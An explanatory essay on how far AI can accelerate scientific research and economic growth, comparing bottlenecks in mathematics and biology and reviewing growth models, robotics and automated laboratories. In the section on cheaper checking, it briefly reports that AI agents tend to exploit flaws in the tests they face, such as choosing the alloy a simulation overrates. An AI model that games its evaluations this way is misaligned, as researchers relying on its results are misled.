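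The last column is higher because the laboratory can replace some expensive work with cheap work, for example by running thousands of simulations and doing fewer experiments. Its figures also depend on the assumption that money can speed up the remaining work. A laboratory with a larger budget can buy more mice but can't make them age faster, so the "instant" column is the better guide for projects with long waits.

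The model also quantifies what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the marginal returns to intelligence. If AI accounts for 20 percent of a laboratory's spending, making the AI 1 percent better speeds up progress by 0.2 percent. As AI gets better at the same tasks, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on those tasks, so the next improvement speeds up progress by less. The returns rise again only if AI takes over more tasks.

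The size of *f* depends on the field. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* assumes that a biomedical project spends 5 percent of its time on reading and forming hypotheses. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the other delays he lists make a low number plausible. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some diseases appear only once the animals are old. Ethics committees, contracts between universities and peer review add more time.

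He also describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To get the time down, the company built its own animal facility, had its experimental procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby.

AI can speed up research more than Amdahl's law suggests if it reduces the number of experiments as well as the thinking time between them. Suppose the seven months in the example are seven month-long experiments, and that choosing experiments better gets the same answer in four. If reading and analysis are also instant, the project takes four months instead of ten, which is 2.5 times as fast. This could speed up the project much more than instant reading and analysis alone, but only if the AI chooses experiments better than the scientists do.

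### What scientists said in 2026

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, has the best recent data on where research gets stuck. Its data come from an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

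About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years, according to Hall. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), citing an interview with Mihai Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and that the share was closer to a third in engineering and the physical sciences.

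The survey may exaggerate the change. The scientists came from online panels, so it may include too many people who use AI often. Their answers are also impressions of the past two years, and nobody timed the projects. Fewer than half of the scientists said that their bottleneck had moved downstream.

A growing backlog is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and a tool that produces hypotheses in minutes will lengthen the list even if most of them are bad. Codreanu told Gamble that the study hadn't looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Programs can't yet tell good ideas from bad ones very reliably. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas related to their own papers, and automated judges agreed with them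 only weakly.

The scientists in the Google study said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 1.21 times as much work. But nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking what the AI had produced, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the saved time, the figure drops to 1.15. Both figures assume that the scientists' own hours limit the work, which isn't true when they are waiting for cells to grow.

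So far, scientists seem to use AI mostly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that over half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had signed up for OpenAI's plan for academic researchers, so they were probably more optimistic than most scientists.

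### Mathematics and the laboratory

In mathematics, a computer can both write a proof and check it. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. The check needs no materials, and if it fails, the program shows which step failed.

AI has settled famous problems both this way and with more ordinary proofs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists several results from OpenAI. One of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI has also announced a proof, made using up to 10,000 AI agents, that a smooth flow of an incompressible fluid can break down in a finite time. The proof concerns a version of the equations that aircraft designers solve approximately, but it does not give them the drag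 of a wing.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model evidently failed on most of the problems, but this hardly mattered because a failed attempt takes so little computing.

Another of DeBardeleben's examples is a table mathematicians keep of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of connections and can reach any other in a limited number of steps. In 2026, people had broken records in the table 192 times by 7 October, improving 80 of its 126 entries. The history of earlier updates is incomplete, and AI may not be responsible for all of the increase, but the increase came just as AI systems for this kind of search became available.

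Biologists don't get the same burst of progress from a machine that produces good guesses. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. If a compound fails in mice, the theory may be wrong, or the problem may be the dose, the timing or the strain of mouse.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 answers to a question and exactly one is right. A proof checker could find the right one in an afternoon, but a laboratory that tests 50 a month would need 20 months to try them all. If the laboratory's test also passes 5 percent of the wrong answers, about 50 of them will remain alongside the right one, and the laboratory will need a second round of experiments to tell them apart.

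In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to advance science unevenly because physical experiments limit some fields more than others. Materials scientists need scarce elements for some experiments, and particle physicists need machines that take years to build. Google DeepMind, which has its own laboratory in London's Francis Crick Institute, acknowledges that even an automated laboratory can't make a cell line grow or a chemical reaction run faster.

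### What else differs between the fields

The contrast between mathematics and biology is good evidence that abundant reasoning isn't enough to speed up biology as it has sped up mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the need for experiments fully explains the difference, because mathematics has several other advantages.

Developers can train AI on mathematics by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers. Easy checking therefore made the models better at mathematics as well as letting them work faster. Mathematicians also write down most of what they know, whereas much laboratory skill, such as getting a cell line to grow, is not described in papers. Hall notes that AI companies have pursued famous mathematical problems partly to show off their models.

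People also judge progress in mathematics and biology at different stages. A proof counts once it is correct, even if nobody ever uses it, but people tend to judge biology by new medicines, which come many years after the discovery. If they judged biology the way they judge mathematics, AlphaFold's predictions would make progress in parts of it look very fast.

AI has quickly improved both weather forecasting and protein prediction, so it can make fast progress in subjects that concern the physical world. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, from weather stations that would be running anyway. Protein researchers could train and test their models on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AI's progress in a physical subject seems to depend on how much new evidence costs to collect and how much people have already collected. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI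 in Science*, likewise expect AI's returns to differ between fields with plenty of data, such as parts of biology, and fields with little, such as areas of physics where surprising observations are rare.

Mathematics now has a human bottleneck too. Thang Luong, who leads one of Google DeepMind's mathematics projects, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. The software Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still need time to understand it and decide what to ask next.

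### Can AI make the checking cheaper?

If AI gets much better at reasoning, it should also get better at choosing and interpreting experiments. DeBardeleben raises this objection to his own argument and answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. He is right, but better reasoning could still considerably reduce the number of new measurements a given discovery needs.

Simulations can replace some experiments. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them to filter out bad candidates but not to confirm good ones. They point out that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in any test they face. For example, an agent searching for the strongest alloy in a simulation may find the one whose strength the simulation overestimates most.

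Old data can help too, but it often can't show what caused a result. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug die more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but they usually need an experiment to rule out the effects of unrecorded ones.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that more targeted treatments will split patients into groups too small to test. This worry is more justified for rare side effects than for benefits. Suppose a drug helps a quarter of patients and does nothing for the others. In a trial with every kind of patient, its average effect is a quarter as large, so the trial needs about 16 times as many people as one that tests only the patients it can help. The targeted trial has to recruit from a pool a quarter of the size, but it can still find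 enough patients four times as fast. Rare side effects are harder to detect in small groups because detecting them takes thousands of patients.

Some experiments have become far cheaper, and DNA sequencing is the best example. Engineers brought its price down largely by reading millions of fragments at the same time. Running more tests at once works less well when a study has to measure what happens over time. A company testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years can enrol more people to get a more precise answer, but it still has to follow them for ten years.

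## Could AI researchers and robots close the gap?

For most of their history, computers did calculations for researchers, who still had to decide what to calculate and then run the experiments. AI systems can now make some of those decisions, and robots may take over more of the experimenting and building. If machines could do all of this work, a shortage of people would no longer hold back progress. Economists who take that possibility seriously still make very different forecasts. One of Jones and Tonetti's simulations has American income per person growing by 2.5 percent a year in 2075, while another has it becoming infinite around 2060.

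### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known case that AI could speed up progress beyond its past pace. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect them to solve everything at once, because slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and the limits of physics all reduce the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence speeds up progress. He thinks a clever enough system would get around most of these obstacles, but not the limits of physics.

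For biology, he predicts that such AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, such as cheap DNA sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made some of them much sooner. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 1987, but nobody built the tool until 2012. An AI system that shortened such delays would speed up progress without making any single experiment faster. But researchers needed some of those 25 years to sequence many bacteria and find out by experiment what the repeats were for.

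Biology could speed up tenfold even if each drug took as long to develop as it does now. If laboratories started ten times as many good projects each year from 2027, then on the Lilly timetable of 13.5 years per drug, patients would start getting ten times as many new drugs each year in about 2040. Amodei's forecast is therefore easier to believe for discoveries than for treatments, at least within 10 years. Ten times as many trials would also need ten times as many patients, unless the drugs worked so much better that each trial could be smaller.

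Faster medical progress might barely show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that the health gains from AI-based research could matter more to people than its effect on economic growth.

### When does a feedback loop run away?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as today's. Its argument starts from increasing returns. A country that doubles its workers, machines and buildings should be able to double its output by copying what it already does. It would also have twice as many people looking for new ideas, which cost almost nothing to copy, so its output should more than double.

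For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop ended when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI could restore it, because a company can build more AI workers as soon as it has the money. Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

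Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly progress gets harder, which Bloom and colleagues measure with β. In their model, 1 percent more research effort eventually makes a technology 1/β percent better. Suppose AI does all the research, and each 1 percent improvement in the technology lets the same budget pay for 1 percent more AI researchers.

- For chips, β is 0.2, so the extra researchers eventually improve chips by another 5 percent. Each round is bigger than the last, and the loop runs away.
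- For the whole economy, β is a little over 3, so the extra researchers add only about 0.3 percent. The next round adds about 0.1 percent, and the loop fades out.

(The figure for chips counts transistors, which overstates how much more useful each generation of chips is.)

Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain accelerating growth separately can do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips that can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If each 1 percent of progress leads to another 0.6 percent through the first loop and 0.5 percent through the second, neither loop could sustain itself alone, but their combined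 1.1 percent is enough to overcome diminishing returns.

In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth first. A new chip factory, for example, typically takes several years to build and equip.

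Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that a single feedback loop could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgments rather than measurements, but the order makes sense because a second doubling of software efficiency may be harder to find than the first, while a second chip factory makes as many chips as the first. The loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because they involve the most construction.

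More research may not lead to more breakthroughs, either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI helps companies combine ideas from distant fields but also helps their competitors replace them sooner. Past a certain level of automation, companies may prefer small, safe improvements because a breakthrough wouldn't stay profitable for long. The paper cites a study in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Adopters may have been more productive to begin with, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in output.

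Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the loop into a simulation that anyone can run online. It works in three steps:

1. Investors pay for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these determine the amount of effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more chips.
2. The computing power used to train AI determines what share of tasks AI can do. The computing power used to run it determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task.
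3. The extra output pays for more AI.

The model slows this process by making rapid construction expensive and by limiting energy. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. But the model doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so with enough computing power, AI takes over plumbing in the same way as bookkeeping. We therefore can't learn much from it about whether physical work will be the bottleneck.

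### Two simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti's model contains a similar loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. But tasks substitute poorly for one another (σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3), so the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others. The table compares the two settings in the March 2026 version.

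| | History continues | Whole economy improves like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some essential tasks stay human |
| Strength of the feedback loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

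Slides that Jones showed in May put growth in the fast case at 13 percent by 2040, perhaps because the figure came from another version of the model.

The loop's strength, Φ, plays the same role as the 1.1 in the earlier example. At 0.95 it falls just short of running away, and growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula:

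Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth.

If people improve 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and initial growth is 3 percent (including population growth), Φ is 0.98. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise Φ to 1.11, and growth would explode. But by another approximation in the paper, the explosion would be 1 / ((Φ − 1) × growth in income per person) years away, or about 450 years if income per person grows 2 percent a year. A small change in σ can therefore decide whether growth ever explodes without affecting people alive today.

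The real economy has already fallen behind the fast simulation, which starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent. American output per hour has grown by only 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. If all machines do begin to improve like computers, but later than the simulation assumes, the date of around 2060 would also come later.

Jones and Tonetti also test what happens if people always have to do some of the work. Their examples of tasks that people may still have to do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6-fold, or more if displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those jobs. In the slow simulation, keeping the last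 few tasks human makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the fast one, income becomes infinite only if machines take over those tasks too.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 and calculate three scenarios up to 2030. American GDP in 2030 exceeds its level without AI by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the middle one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year.

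Hardly any of that growth comes from faster research. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. That increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but raises it by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because in their model new ideas don't speed up automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics. Most of the 15 percent comes from AI taking over work that people do now, so growth at that rate couldn't last unless AI kept taking over more work.

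### Unwritten skills and slow adoption

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made a broader case for continuity in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They argue that the hardest tasks will limit what AI can do for the economy, and that many of those tasks are physical. Experts also know much that has never been written down. Someone who has never cooked can't make a great dinner just by following a detailed recipe, and an AI system trained on text may have the same problem in a factory or a laboratory.

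Some of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts have held up poorly. They quoted an analyst who thought it would be impractically expensive to train AI with ten times more computing power, but the computing power used for training has kept growing about fivefold a year. Their argument about adoption has held up better. London still employed Underground drivers decades after it had the technology to do some or all of their work. Ramani and Wang also point out that housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up more than a third of American GDP, and that regulation and complicated physical work slow all four.

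Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and changing how people and organisations work, which takes time. Better AI can speed up invention without speeding up the other two. Where mistakes can kill people, developers also need experience from real use, which they can gain only gradually.

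The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay. Factory owners had to replace buildings designed around steam engines, whereas a new company could start with AI workers, with no old routines to change. It would still need permits, equipment and customers, so starting fresh would help a software company much more than a hospital.

Vinding doubts that human intelligence is the main bottleneck. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as good as ours, he argues, so most progress since then must have come from better tools and accumulated knowledge. In his view, AI that surpassed every human mental ability would remove only one of many constraints, and growth would continue roughly as before. The history he cites shows that similar brains achieve far more with better tools. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if millions of times as many minds used today's tools, because nothing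 like that has ever happened.

### How fast would automation have to spread?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints on growth. In July 2026, Peter McCluskey argued in Bayesian Investor that timing matters more. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones showed. This is mainly because he expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030.

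Jones and Tonetti's equations show how much automation such growth would take. If machines can do their tasks in almost unlimited amounts, and people move to the tasks that remain, the growth rate depends on how quickly those remaining tasks are automated. When the number of tasks left to people shrinks by *x* percent a year, output per person grows by about *x* / (1 − σ) percent a year, plus any improvement in the people themselves. The table gives the *x* needed for different growth rates.

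| Growth in output per person | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 21% | 15% | 7.5% |

(These are logarithmic rates.) Jones and Tonetti estimate that the tasks left to people have shrunk by 1.7 percent a year since 1950. For growth to reach 30 percent, those tasks would have to shrink about nine times as fast if σ is 0.5 and twelve times as fast if it is 0.3. For growth to keep accelerating, *x* would have to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough, and this gives a rough idea of what that would require.

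McCluskey expects such speed because AI has become general. Earlier machines took over tasks one at a time, but a robot that could learn any manual job would take over thousands at once. He thinks such robots are close because AI has improved rapidly at cognitive tasks, and his evidence includes a chart by the evaluator METR of the length of tasks AI can complete. Most of that evidence comes from software, so it supports his forecast for office work much better than his forecast for plumbers.

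He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This claim is too strong, because a shortage of energy or copper can hold back output as a shortage of workers can. But people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train new workers, so growth could still be far faster than it is today.

### Building robots

Robots that make more robots may matter more for growth than AI researchers do. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not.

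If machines do all the work, the economy grows at about

s × v − δ,

where *s* is the share of output that people invest in new machines, *v* is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's settings for today's economy are 20 percent, 40 cents and 5 percent, which give growth of 3 percent. If a dollar of robots produced a dollar's worth of goods a year, the same rate of investment would give 15 percent. Investing half of all output would give 45 percent.

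Few general-purpose robots have been made so far. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, while the world has more than 3 billion workers. If shipments tripled every year, they would reach about 3 million in 2030. Even if McCluskey is right about what robots will be able to do by then, there would be too few to change world economic growth that year.

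His forecast for 2040 is harder to rule out. Yearly sales of electric cars rose from roughly 10,000 in 2010 to more than 17 million in 2024. If humanoid sales grew at that pace, robot makers would sell about 20 million in 2039. A robot that worked day and night might replace three or four people, so this would be a very large industry, but matching the human workforce would still take many years. Faster growth is possible, because a humanoid contains far less material than a car and robots could help build the factories.

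Robots' abilities have improved faster than their numbers. In 2023 Ramani and Wang cited tying shoelaces as an example of an easy task that robots still couldn't do. A year later, a pair of robot arms in Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed project tied them. The arms had learned from thousands of demonstrations in which people guided them by remote control. They failed more often when the shoe wasn't neatly in place.

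A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time, and factories need far more reliability than that. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots made by the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, by Figure's account. The work was useful, but it was a single repeated job of the kind that ordinary industrial robots already do. The company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have people control it remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

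Jones points to self-driving cars as an example of how long physical automation can take. Robot cars completed a desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005. Waymo's driverless taxis took about another twenty years to reach hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. A home robot faces a greater variety of tasks than a taxi, though its mistakes are usually less dangerous.

It is also unclear how much of the problem more computing power could solve. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as many operations as an hour of mental work. In his example, machines can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. But he assumes that computing power grows by only 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have recently, physical work would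 take 20 years instead of 92. His figure for physical work, which he calls a rough estimate, is also equivalent to running a few hundred H100 chips for each robot, whereas developers have run recent robot-control programs on a single graphics card. Hardware and training data seem to be bigger obstacles than computing power.

Simulation can supply some of the missing data. Developers teach robots to walk by running thousands of virtual copies at once and varying the friction and weight so that the skill carries over to a real machine. This works less well for teaching robots to use their hands, because cloth, cables and slippery objects are hard to simulate accurately.

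### Biology laboratories without biologists

Ramani and Wang's example of a research bottleneck was a scientist moving fluids between test tubes. Machines can already do this for some experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the AI model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. The model proposed mixtures, machines prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After trying more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies had cut the cost of making the test protein by 40 percent.

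The experiment suited automation unusually well, although people still prepared and loaded the materials. Each test took hours, the machines could run many in parallel, and a simple measurement showed how much protein each mixture had made. A study of ageing in mice has none of these advantages. Automated laboratories can therefore add a good deal of support to Amodei's forecast for research on proteins and cells, but much less for research on slow diseases.

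A good enough simulation of a cell would let biologists skip many experiments. In a 2025 study, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested AI models built to do part of this, predicting how switching genes on or off would change the activity of a cell's other genes. None did better than very simple formulas, such as adding up the separate effects of each gene. Newer models may well do better, particularly as automated laboratories produce more training data, but developers would still have to measure real cells to know whether to trust the predictions.

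### Faster progress in software

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from AI companies. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

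This is the kind of loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, but it concerns software, which developers can copy for almost nothing and test within hours. Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already doing a useful part of the software research, but METR didn't measure progress in other sectors, such as whether anyone was designing better engines or curing diseases sooner.
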